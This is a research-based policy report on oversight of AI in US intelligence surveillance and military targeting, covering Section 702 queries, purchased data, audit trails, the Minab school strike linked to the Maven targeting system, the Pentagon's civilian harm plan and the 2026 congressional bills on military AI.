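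The court could use this power to control automated analysis, for example by refusing to approve search procedures that don't mention language models or by demanding error rates for software that picks new targets. However, it reviews procedures, not each choice of target, and depends heavily on the government to report breaches. A ranking model that loses 40 percent of important messages doesn't breach any procedure, so nobody would have to report it. The court has not published its March order, so outsiders can't tell whether it asked about AI.

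Limits on searching for Americans are the most disputed control. When Congress last renewed the law, in 2024, it wrote the FBI's internal approval steps for these searches into statute. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House on a tied vote. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The government described the 2025 figure as "slightly increased", which understates a 34 percent rise, but it is still a small fraction of the 2022 figure.

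### Whether a machine scan is a search

Those counts are meaningful only if the FBI counts everything that works like a search. Under the 2018 version of the law, a query means using "one or more terms to retrieve" Americans' communications from the stored data. This definition fits an analyst who types an American's email address into a search box, but it is less clear how it applies to a language model.

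Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent to find out who helped a foreign target rent a warehouse. The agent reads the target's messages, finds an American's name and searches the database for it. This search should count as a query because it uses a term to retrieve communications, even though no person chose the term or asked a supervisor to approve it. One vague request could set off hundreds of such searches.

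Now suppose a model reads every stored message, scores each for signs of smuggling and shows the analyst the top 50. Several are from Americans. Nobody used a search term, so a government lawyer could argue that no query took place, although the Americans have lost as much privacy as if the analyst had searched for them by name.

A dispute of this kind has already arisen over much simpler software. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general described an FBI tool that let staff filter a target's communications by participant. The FBI had not treated this filtering as a query, but the department's national security lawyers concluded that it could be one, so the published query counts may be too low.

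The courts have not settled the constitutional question either. In a decision made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that the FBI had needed a warrant to search Section 702 data for a US resident's messages, but that case concerned searches by people. The European Court of Human Rights came closer to the issue in 2021, when it held in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* that privacy rights apply at every stage of bulk interception, including automated selection, and that the intrusion grows as the process moves towards an analyst reading the messages.

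This graduated approach makes more sense than an all-or-nothing rule. If every automated scan needed a warrant, an agency couldn't run a spam filter without one. But if nothing counted as a search until a person read the original message, a model could write a profile of every American in the database without conducting a search. A workable rule would count any software output about an identifiable American as the result of a query, whether or not anyone typed a name. The system would have to log the searches an AI agent runs on its own so that inspectors could count them.

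### Executive Order 12333 and purchased data

Much American intelligence collection falls outside Section 702. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most collection abroad that FISA doesn't cover. No court approves this collection. Agencies follow procedures that the attorney general has approved, so an overseer depends on those procedures and their definitions.

Under the Defense Department's 1982 rules, electronic data counted as "collected" only once someone had processed it into intelligible form. An agency could have argued that a foreign-language recording was not yet collected while it waited for translation. A 2016 manual replaced this with a stricter rule that counts information as collected when the department receives it, except for data that only momentarily passes through a computer. If a model scans a stream of messages and keeps one in a thousand,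 an agency might use this exception to argue that it never collected the other 999, even though the model analysed them all. The rules for collected information would then not cover the discarded messages, which would also go unrecorded.

Agencies can also buy data, including phone locations that brokers get from apps. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it didn't think it needed a warrant to buy and use Americans' phone locations, although the Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that police generally need one to obtain such records from a phone company. In November 2026 more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to close this "data broker loophole".

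Automated analysis makes purchased data far more revealing. A broker may remove the names from a set of phone locations, but software can still find where each phone spends the night and the working day, a combination few people share. It can then match the phones to purchased records of donations or medical visits. Software can do this for a whole city, while a human analyst could spend an afternoon on one person. Controls on the purchase alone don't address this, because the privacy loss comes from combining records that each seem fairly harmless. Anthropic had this sort of use in mind when it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans.

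### The oversight board and the inspectors general

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive branch agency whose members can see classified programs, was the body best placed to examine these questions across agencies. Its 2023 report on Section 702 revealed that the government had won approval to use a new "highly sensitive technique" in 2022. A majority of the board recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval for searches for information about Americans.

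In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one member, two short of a quorum. Mondaq mentions a more recent board report that found Section 702 "remains highly valuable", so the board's work has not stopped entirely. But a report from one member and staff can't show whether people with different political views agree after seeing the same secret evidence. *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), a Homeland Security News Wire opinion article in favour of warrants, describes the program's oversight bodies as "deliberately disabled".

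Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, are still operating. The Justice Department's inspector general published the account of the FBI's filtering tool nine months after Trump had dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. An inspector who fears dismissal may therefore avoid the most sensitive subjects, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

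Inspectors general can read the logs and interview the analysts, which makes them better suited than a court to testing a triage system. They could plant test messages, trace missed warnings and compare a model's summaries with the originals. They would need the authority to insert test material into a live system and staff who understand machine learning. They also usually investigate after the event, so a poor model could run for years before anyone examined it.

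### Prior approval in the Netherlands

The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two independent bodies. The Investigatory Powers Commission (TIB in Dutch) checks a minister's approval of the most intrusive powers before the services can use them, and its decisions are binding. A review committee, the CTIVD, examines what the services then do. Britain similarly requires a judicial commissioner to approve a minister's warrant.

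Dutch law also bars the intelligence services from taking measures against a person solely because of the results of automated analysis. The services need prior approval for some analysis of bulk-intercepted metadata (records of who contacted whom) to identify people. An American analyst working under Executive Order 12333 needs no comparable approval from outside the executive branch.

In 2022 the CTIVD, the Dutch intelligence oversight committee, published a report on software that the two Dutch services used to search large numbers of online sources, including commercial collections of personal data. The services had treated this as ordinary research in open sources, which needs little authorisation. The committee concluded that the law provided too few safeguards for tools that could reveal so much about a person. American agencies face a similar problem with purchased data, but no US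 body appears to have published a comparable review of the tools that analyse it.

The Dutch intelligence services complained that prior approval was too slow and rigid against foreign hackers, who change servers within hours. A temporary law that took effect in 2024 moved some checks from before an operation to during it, and gave the CTIVD power to stop operations. This may suit AI better, because the CTIVD can look at a model's actual output, while a commission that approves its use in advance can't know what it will flag or miss. But neither body appears to have published a triage model's error rate, so the Dutch public knows little more than Americans do about how much the software misses.

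### The case that machines intrude less

Intelligence agencies argue that automation can protect privacy. If software discards 999 irrelevant messages and shows an analyst only one, nobody reads the other 999. No analyst can then gossip about those messages, recognise a former girlfriend in them or remember them after they are deleted. Software can also hide Americans' names until a supervisor agrees to reveal them, and log every access more reliably than a person would.

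This has some merit, because NSA staff have misused intercepts to spy on partners and former partners, and a system that showed analysts fewer messages would give them fewer opportunities to do so. A 2020 RUSI study of AI and national security, commissioned by the British signals agency GCHQ, found that some people in the field thought AI would reduce intrusion because staff would see less personal data, while others thought the intrusion was the same whether a person or an algorithm processed the data.

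The argument that automated triage protects privacy works best when the amount of material stays fixed. Suppose 50 analysts read 10,000 messages a day to find 20 useful ones. If software lets them find the same 20 by reading 500, they read 9,500 fewer private messages. But an agency that can process more material has a reason to collect more. If it uses the same software to scan ten million messages, analysts may still read only 500, but many more people will have a machine-generated score that could be used against them at a border crossing or to put them on a target list.

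An agency that claims to have reduced intrusion could report how many people's messages its software analysed, how many people's messages its staff opened, and how many people it gave a lasting score or file. If only the second number fell, the agency has moved much of the intrusion from staff to software.

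## Recording decisions and investigating civilian harm

A mistranslated call, a hurried review or an old database entry can lead to a strike on the wrong building, and the damage looks much the same whatever the cause. To find the cause, investigators need records from before the strike. Armies have long kept target folders, written orders and video from aircraft. Software adds steps, such as producing a ranking or a summary, that are recorded only if programmers have built it to save them.

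### What an audit trail must hold

Suppose a system nominates a house as a rocket store, an officer approves it, and the strike kills a family. An investigator would need at least these records:

| Record | Questions that go unanswered without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Had anyone tested this version? Has the supplier changed it since? |
| Inputs and their dates | Was the information wrong or old, or did the software misread good information? |
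| Output as the reviewer saw it | Did the screen show weaknesses, such as the age of a photograph? |
| Confidence score | Did a guess appear as a near certainty? |
| Changes that people made | Did the error come from the software or from someone who edited its output? |
| Time spent and items opened | Could the reviewer have checked the evidence? |
| Approver | Who accepted the risk to civilians, and did they have the authority? |
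| Result | Was it a rocket store, and who died? |

Investigators who have the model version and the inputs can run the system again. If the system nominated a house as a target using a three-year-old photograph, they can substitute a recent one and see whether it still nominates the house. If it doesn't, the old photograph probably led to the nomination. With a language model, they might need 100 runs to learn how often its summary leaves out the sentence that mattered.

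The audit trail must contain copies of the inputs, not links to them. After a bad strike, someone will rightly correct the database entry. If the audit trail only links to that entry, investigators will find the corrected version and can't prove what the reviewer saw.

Such records would be easy to store. At a gigabyte each, records for the roughly 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first weeks of the Iran war would take up 13 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. The stronger objections are that the records would be valuable to an enemy, and that officers who expect a prosecutor to read their notes may stop writing down their doubts. US military aviation deals with the second problem by holding two inquiries after a serious crash, a safety investigation that can promise witnesses confidentiality and a legal one. An army could do the same after strikes, though bereaved families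 would reasonably object if the confidential inquiry were the only one.

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

A US air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in February 2024. He appears to have died in the wave of strikes on 2 February, when US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. A Central Command official told Bloomberg that month that machine learning had helped find targets for those strikes. But the US military later told Airwars that it could not determine whether it had used AI in particular strikes.

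This could mean that nobody recorded which nominations came from software, or that the records exist but nobody can match them to strikes. Fixing the first problem would require new logging, while a common reference number for each target might solve the second. In either case, al-Rawi's family can't find out whether an algorithm picked the place where he died. Quite possibly none did, since AI may have helped with only some of the 85 targets.

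The missing link also makes the humanitarian case for military AI hard to test, because the military can't compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that didn't.

### What hit the school in Minab, and how many died

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, which draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The officials said that two US Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds, and that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

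President Trump at first suggested that Iran had carried out the Minab school strike, and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. But weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Shalev (2026) reports in a newsletter, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, that Admiral Cooper of Central Command conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The United States has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

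Reported death tolls differ, and most come from Iranian officials. Shalev reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, though the categories he listed (120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician) add up to 155. Independent investigators, whom Shalev does not name, counted 157, including 123 children. Iran's government usually gives 168. Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime* uses that figure for children and teachers together, while ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives 168 students plus 14 teachers.

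The higher figure for students is probably a mistake. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state media report, gives an Iranian total of 168 that includes 123 children, the same number as in the count of 157. The remaining disagreement therefore seems to be mostly about how many adults died. In March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed any toll. There is more evidence now, and it is reasonable to put the total between 150 and 170, including at least 120 children.

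The number and timing of the strikes are also unsettled. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* refers to two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart, while Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* describes two or possibly three. If the gap was about 40 minutes, investigators should ask whether anyone looked at the result of the first strike before the second missile arrived.

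### Old intelligence and a warning in the wrong system

The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images indicate that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, brightly painted walls and playground markings. Yet the US targeting database still listed the site as a military facility in 2026. ARY News, citing a *New York Times* report, says Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

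According to the Los Angeles Times, at least one American analyst saw changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. The warning never reached the people who chose the targets, and so far as is known, nobody read it and overruled it.

Even a perfect audit trail of the targeting software would not have revealed this, because it would have shown only an entry marked as a military site and staff who treated it as one. Investigators found the 2019 note only because they looked beyond the records of the strike. Investigators need access to every agency that held information about a place, even if the software never received that information.

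### What AI contributed at Minab

Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes for staff. Some Central Command personnel also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

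Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to believe such software does more than the contract promises.

On this account, the school was mistaken for a barracks because people had put the wrong label in a database years earlier, not because an algorithm misidentified it. The same label could have led staff working entirely on paper to the same building. AI may still have contributed by speeding up the work in which someone might have looked at a recent image, and by giving some staff a false sense that a check had taken place. That false sense is a form of automation bias that leads to errors of omission.

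The officials' account has gaps that matter a great deal for judging AI's part:

- whether software or a planner moved the site up to the first day's list;
- whether the screen showed when anyone had last checked the entry;
- whether a language model summarised or ranked anything about the site;
- who approved the target, and how long they had.

The officials are credible because they worked on the inquiry, but they spoke anonymously and chose what to disclose. Blaming software can also be convenient for an organisation whose own staff left an entry out of date for about nine years.

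Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. This is a sensible use of AI, since software can compare thousands of entries with recent imagery faster than any staff. But the function could strengthen the belief that misled people before Minab. Planting outdated entries would show staff how many they can expect it to catch.

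### The unpublished investigation

In March Hegseth announced a formal investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said, according to Fox News. ARY News reported that month that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but the *New York Times* had described a preliminary internal finding, not a public admission.

The full report has not appeared. In July The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. By September the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold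 the report until after the elections at the earliest, though the timing was not final. The department said publicly that the investigation was still going on. On 22 November the Russian news site 72news, citing *The Atlantic*, reported that the department had still not explained the causes, and it does not appear to have done so by early December.

The report presumably describes intelligence methods that Iran would benefit from knowing, and Trump is considering new strikes. These are good reasons to black out passages, but they don't justify delaying the whole report. The department could publish the date of the last image anyone checked, the number of people who reviewed the site and whether Maven displayed a warning, without telling Iran much it could use.

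Meanwhile, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran has carried out an outside investigation. On 17 September it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and at a sports centre in Lamerd (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. It concluded that the US failure to update its targeting data and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence".

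The mission concluded that the school was the "intended point of impact", meaning that the missiles landed where someone had aimed them. The planners could still have believed that it was a military building, so Truthout goes too far in presenting this as a finding that the United States intended to hit a civilian target. The mission instead found the planners reckless, which means that they knew of a substantial risk and went ahead anyway. It based this partly on public statements in which Trump and Hegseth dismissed practices meant to protect civilians. These are decent evidence of the leadership's attitude but weak evidence of what a particular officer knew about one building in Minab.

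The mission is not a court, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction. The mission had no access to American records because the US government did not respond to its requests. The Pentagon declined to comment on the findings, and a White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

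An Iranian vice president says Iran has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries. Sputnik took the claim from Iranian state television, so it needs confirmation. Courts usually refuse to hear claims against a foreign state over the acts of its armed forces, and American law bars most claims over combat abroad. The cases may therefore end before any judge orders the United States to hand over records.

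### The civilian harm action plan

Investigating civilian deaths properly takes trained staff and a place to store their findings. The Biden administration tried to provide both after a drone strike based on a misidentification killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. In August 2022 the Defense Department issued the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported on 13 May 2026 that the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives.

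In February 2025 the plan had been mostly on schedule, with some delays. The evaluators thought only 10 of the 133 actions were at risk of missing the deadline. They rated six or seven of the objectives as mostly complete (the report gives both numbers) and the rest as partially complete.

That same month, the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary separately proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises military commands. The Army also wanted to scrap the whole plan. Much of the department stopped work on the plan before Hegseth announced a decision, and by July 2025 the evaluators considered all 11 objectives at risk. Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026.

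The Army stopped funding a database that was due to go into use on 1 October 2025 and would have held reports of civilian harm in a standard format. Users who tested the database had also found it unusable. The plan's steering committee met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024 but had not met again by September 2025. Staff left or moved to other work, and an official at one command said the command had largely given up its civilian harm personnel and duties by March 2025. The Los Angeles Times reports that headcount across several teams fell by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

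No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine in recent years. It is unclear whether one would have saved the school, though the chances seem fairly good, since the teams' work includes mapping a target's civilian surroundings and the playground was visible in commercial satellite images. But one remaining person could not have mapped the surroundings of the first day's 1,000 targets.

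The department may change its own plan, but it can't drop duties that Congress wrote into law. One statute requires a policy on civilian casualties that includes uniform ways of recording and investigating them. Another requires the defense secretary to operate the Center. The department asked Congress to repeal the second statute in May 2025, but a year later the inspector general's report still treated it as in force. The Army had designed the abandoned database to serve three of the nine purposes the law sets for the Center.

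Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, answered that the department already complied with both laws because it had named a senior official for civilian casualties and the Center still had full-time staff. He rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan and said that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The inspector general replied that the law also requires the named official to develop the policy and oversee compliance with it. The Joint Staff disputed several findings too, but offered no new evidence. Both recommendations remain unresolved.

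The inspector general's main conclusion is that the department "may not comply" with its civilian harm policy. That wording is mild given the findings that the database was unfunded, the committee idle and the staff dispersed, but there are reasons for some caution. The evaluators studied whether offices had carried out a plan, and did not examine any strike or show that a particular death resulted from these problems. Some of the delay also came before 2025, when hiring was slow and the steering committee took until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for which actions.

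But officials also refused to let the evaluators observe a committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress, and that refusal would have justified stronger language. The timing is also damaging, because the inspector general sent the department a draft on 30 September 2025, five months before the strike on Minab.

The report doesn't discuss AI, but two of its findings apply to it. First, the Joint Staff had not set a common level of certainty that intelligence must reach before a commander treats a target as positively identified. It replied that the plan didn't require one. Without such a level, nobody can say whether a software score of 80 percent is high enough. Second, the Joint Staff had not given investigators a minimum list of questions to answer after civilians die. If the list included whether software nominated the target, the military could answer the question it could not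 answer for Airwars.

Record-keeping was also poor before these cuts. In 2021 the same watchdog found that Central Command's paperwork on civilian casualties was so incomplete that it could not show that its subordinate units had followed policy.

### Clear in law, hard to establish in fact

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. If the attack on the school was unlawful, the United States is responsible for it, and nobody has to prove whether an analyst, a planner or a program was at fault. The UN mission could therefore reach a conclusion about US responsibility without seeing any American logs.

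Holding a person to account is harder, because guilt depends on what that person knew and could have checked. At Minab, nearly everyone involved could point to someone else:

- The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied old data, but could argue that whoever plans a strike must verify the target shortly beforehand.
- The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 wrote them down.
- Central Command's staff believed that Maven would flag stale entries.
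- Palantir's position is that data quality was the government's job.
- The officers who approved the target received it after several earlier stages had passed it.
- Hegseth cut the civilian harm teams, but nothing required those teams to review the site.

Each of these people or organisations may be sincere. The strike happened only because all of them failed, so any of them could have prevented it. The officials called it a cascade of preventable failures. It might be more accurate to say that several groups each failed to look at a recent picture of the building, and that each had some reason to think another group had done so.

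Software makes this harder to investigate. Investigators can ask an analyst what they believed on 27 February, though the analyst may lie. Investigators can test Maven only by running it again. Palantir has changed it since the strike, so unless someone saved the version and data that Central Command used that day, nobody can find out whether it could have flagged the school.

An army can assign each check to a named person in advance. An officer would sign a specific statement, such as "I examined an image taken on 20 February and saw no sign of civilian use," instead of a general approval. Investigators then know whom to ask if the statement is false, and if nobody signed one, they know that the check didn't take place. Palantir's contract and the staff's training should state which checks the software does not perform.

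A junior analyst who signs a decision can also become a scapegoat, a risk Green sees more generally in rules that require human review. The audit trail should also record who set the deadline, how many files the analyst had that day, and who decided how many people would share the work.

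## Scrutiny by legislatures and the public

A defence secretary can shrink the testing office, cut the civilian harm teams and hold back an investigation. A legislature is harder to sideline because it writes the law and approves the funding. But most of the important information about a targeting system is secret, so legislators lack the knowledge they need to regulate it.

### What Congress can do about classified software

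The US Congress can forbid a use of AI, or allow it only after testing. It can also refuse to fund a program, or withhold some of its money until the department meets a condition. Maven would be easier to control this way as a program of record, because legislators could find its budget line and cut it.

Committees can question officials in closed session, demand regular reports and ask GAO for an audit. GAO's reviews of weapons testing and responsible AI produced figures that outsiders could not have collected.

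A reporting requirement has little effect if nothing happens when the report is late. Congress already requires the department to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that senators want to restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. This penalty would affect the officials personally without taking money from the troops.

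Members also have to ask how many targets software nominated, how many people reviewed them, how many targets the reviewers rejected, and how often the software was wrong when testers last checked. An assurance that a person approves every target is not enough without these figures. The department could report them as quarterly totals, which would tell an enemy little. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions on AI targeting and civilian protection for members to put to defence officials.

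Congress then needs people who can understand the answers it gets. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and only some congressional staff have the clearance to read a classified test report. Oversight is also split between the armed services committees, which cover the military, and the intelligence committees, which cover the spy agencies. If software turns intercepted calls into target nominations, each group may assume that the other is looking into it.

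Open hearings inform the public, but officials can say little in them. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that held a hearing in September 2026, can put evidence on the record but can't amend or advance a bill. Commission members who want to change what the Pentagon does have to persuade the committees that write defence law.

### Six Senate bills and what they would reach

In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills on military AI. The table below relies on the detailed comparison in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The last column is an interpretation of how far each mechanism would extend, and the courts or the department might interpret some of them differently.

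| Mechanism | Fullest version | Senator | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | No AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, no AI tracking or profiling of people in the United States, no lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement | Slotkin | The surveillance ban could cover some triage software, but target recommenders would stay legal |
| Certification | Sorts systems by how much human judgement they need, and requires testing throughout their life | Coons and Reed | Mainly autonomous weapons |
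| Accountable commander | One designated commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements | Schiff | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including recommenders built into them |
| Operator training | Specialised training in working with machines | Kelly | Mainly weapons |
| Study of skills | The department assesses where AI improves or weakens its staff's performance | Kelly and Cotton | All military AI, including decision support |
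| Records and monitoring | Documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence AI | Gillibrand | Probably decision support as well as weapons |
| Error rates | No higher than a trained person's | Slotkin | Only autonomous weapons that receive a waiver from the ban |

At Minab, every office could blame another, and a named commander would help with that problem. But the duty in Schiff's bill applies to weapons, and the mistake at Minab was in a target list.

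The error-rate rule looks like the most useful item in the table, because testers can measure error rates. Under it, the defense secretary could waive Slotkin's ban on an autonomous weapon in "extraordinary circumstances" if, among other things, the weapon made no more errors than a person doing similar work. A system that only recommends targets would never need the waiver, so it would never have to meet the standard.

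Even if the rule covered recommenders, it would not address how many targets they nominate. If analysts nominate 100 targets a day with a 3 percent error rate, they make three mistakes. Software with the same error rate that nominates 1,000 makes 30. Just Security describes the first day's strikes on Iran as a similar tenfold increase over what staff could process before Maven. A legislature that wants to protect civilians would have to ask for the number of errors as well as the rate.

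Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for extra review. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time if the software flags its wrong outputs as uncertain. The database entry for the Minab school was wrong, but it may not have looked uncertain.

None of the bills settles how much time or information a reviewer must have. Just Security also notes that none systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm specific to AI, or deals with investigations after strikes involving AI. Kelly's bill would write a civilian harm office into law but does not link it to the sections on AI. The bills' safeguards mostly apply to the final decision to use force, but a target's nomination may have gone wrong several steps earlier.

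### The Senate and House versions of the defence bill

The bills' best chance of becoming law is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy act that Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal year 2027 in June by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority accepted text that largely follows Coons and Reed's bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's.

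The Senate text requires that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They must be able to supervise, intervene in or stop the system's use of force, make sure it complies with the law, and understand the operational context. These requirements are more specific than Directive 3000.09's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Senate text also keeps.

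Just Security describes the section as covering autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, so it would apply to at least some decision-support systems. But the section's wording fits weapons better. An officer can stop a drone's attack, but a program that ranks names uses no force that the officer could stop. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name could argue that they were free to intervene every time. The requirement to understand the operational context is more promising, because someone who has seen only a name and a score would have trouble claiming to meet it.

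The rest of the Senate text is more concrete:

- The department would sort systems into two risk tiers, according to the danger to its own personnel and to civilians, with a required level of human judgement for each.
- Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets. This comes closest to the audit trail that investigators need.
- A repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
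- Staff would receive training in how to question, override or disengage a system.
- The bans would match Slotkin's, but without her waiver.

Dropping the waiver makes the ban on autonomous weapons stricter, but it also seems to remove the error-rate standard, which was part of the waiver. The ban still depends on the word "appropriate". If the department decides that very little human judgement is appropriate for a drone over an empty sea, the ban would not prevent that use.

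The Senate committee would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that these systems work against an enemy who adapts. That office has already lost much of its staff, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress gives the office new duties without restoring the money, Congress will probably get less detailed reports on more systems.

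The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The bill has fewer detailed safeguards but explicitly mentions decision support. It would require the department to update Directive 3000.09 to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Its examples, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, include operational planning, target development and matching weapons with targets. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, told the magazine that the update would be a "big change".

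Maven would fall within that wording almost regardless of how lawyers classify it. The update would also have to cover auditing, testing, training and human intervention, and set different limits for different categories of system. But the House leaves the department to write those limits. An official could satisfy the order with one paragraph on each topic, and a later secretary could weaken them without Congress's approval.

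The House also wants a department-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which would cover faulty summaries as well as faulty drones. But a unit can report only the faults it notices, and it may never recognize a wrong nomination as an incident if everyone approved it.

The best law would combine the House's scope with the Senate's requirements. The committees behind both versions also want the military to use more AI and adopt it sooner. The Senate text urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and requires an ecosystem for AI agents. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a House framework for putting new models into service faster.

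### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The Senate did not debate its version in the summer. On 14 July a motion to begin debate failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports that Democrats objected to the war with Iran. They also objected to the bill's overall cost. The bill then became linked to the talks on military spending, and Senator Tim Kaine, quoted in Defense Daily's *Kaine*, expected the two to "get resolved at the same time". Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control on 3 January 2027.

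On 3 December Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a package that would keep the government funded after 11 December and might include the NDAA. Thune said that the parties were still negotiating and that the text would have to come out that weekend (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Some Democrats wanted the package to cut off money for the war with Iran.

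No final text was public on 3 December, so it is unclear which AI sections survived. The open disputes were about Iran and money. This may help the AI sections, since members of both parties had accepted them in committee and nobody was publicly trying to remove them, but negotiators can also drop a section that has no active defenders. If Congress does not pass the NDAA before 3 January, all of these provisions lapse and the new Congress will have to start again.

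Anyone reading the final act can quickly check whether it covers decision support, which the words "support, recommend, or materially influence" would show. They can also check whether it requires keeping data on how targets were selected, which would give later investigators records to examine, and whether it allows waivers and who may grant them.

### Objections about speed, cost and China

Opponents of new rules can argue that they would slow an army down in a war, but some mechanisms would cause much less delay than others. Certification and training take place before a strike, and incident reporting comes after. Software can save records without making the officer wait. Extra review of uncertain outputs is the mechanism in the Senate bills most likely to add minutes to a decision, and commanders could reasonably ask for an exception when missiles are already in the air.

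The rules could slow new software much more. A requirement to certify every update before use would have ruled out the overnight retraining of Maven's algorithms in 2022. A good statute would let a unit use an urgent update at once, with closer human review, and set a deadline for testing it.

Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports legislative oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty will be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as the technology improves. His concern is reasonable, because a limit that suits a weak model can stay in law for decades after that model is replaced. The NDAA is a fairly good place for such limits, since Congress takes up the act every year and can attach an expiry date to any section.

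Testing is the largest cost because it takes people, ranges and aircraft, but hitting the wrong targets also costs money. If an army fires 1,000 cruise missiles at about $2 million each and one in ten hits a building of no military value, it has wasted $200 million. A test program that halved the error rate for less than $100 million would pay for itself in one such campaign, even without counting the lives saved.

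Competition with China is the hardest objection, because an American law binds only one side. If China attacked Taiwan with software that nominated and struck targets faster than American staff could, a certificate would not help the defenders. This is a strong reason not to forbid fast targeting of ships and launchers in a war between large armies, but it hardly justifies keeping no records or leaving an error rate unmeasured. American commanders would also want to know before such a war whether their software can tell a landing ship from a ferry.

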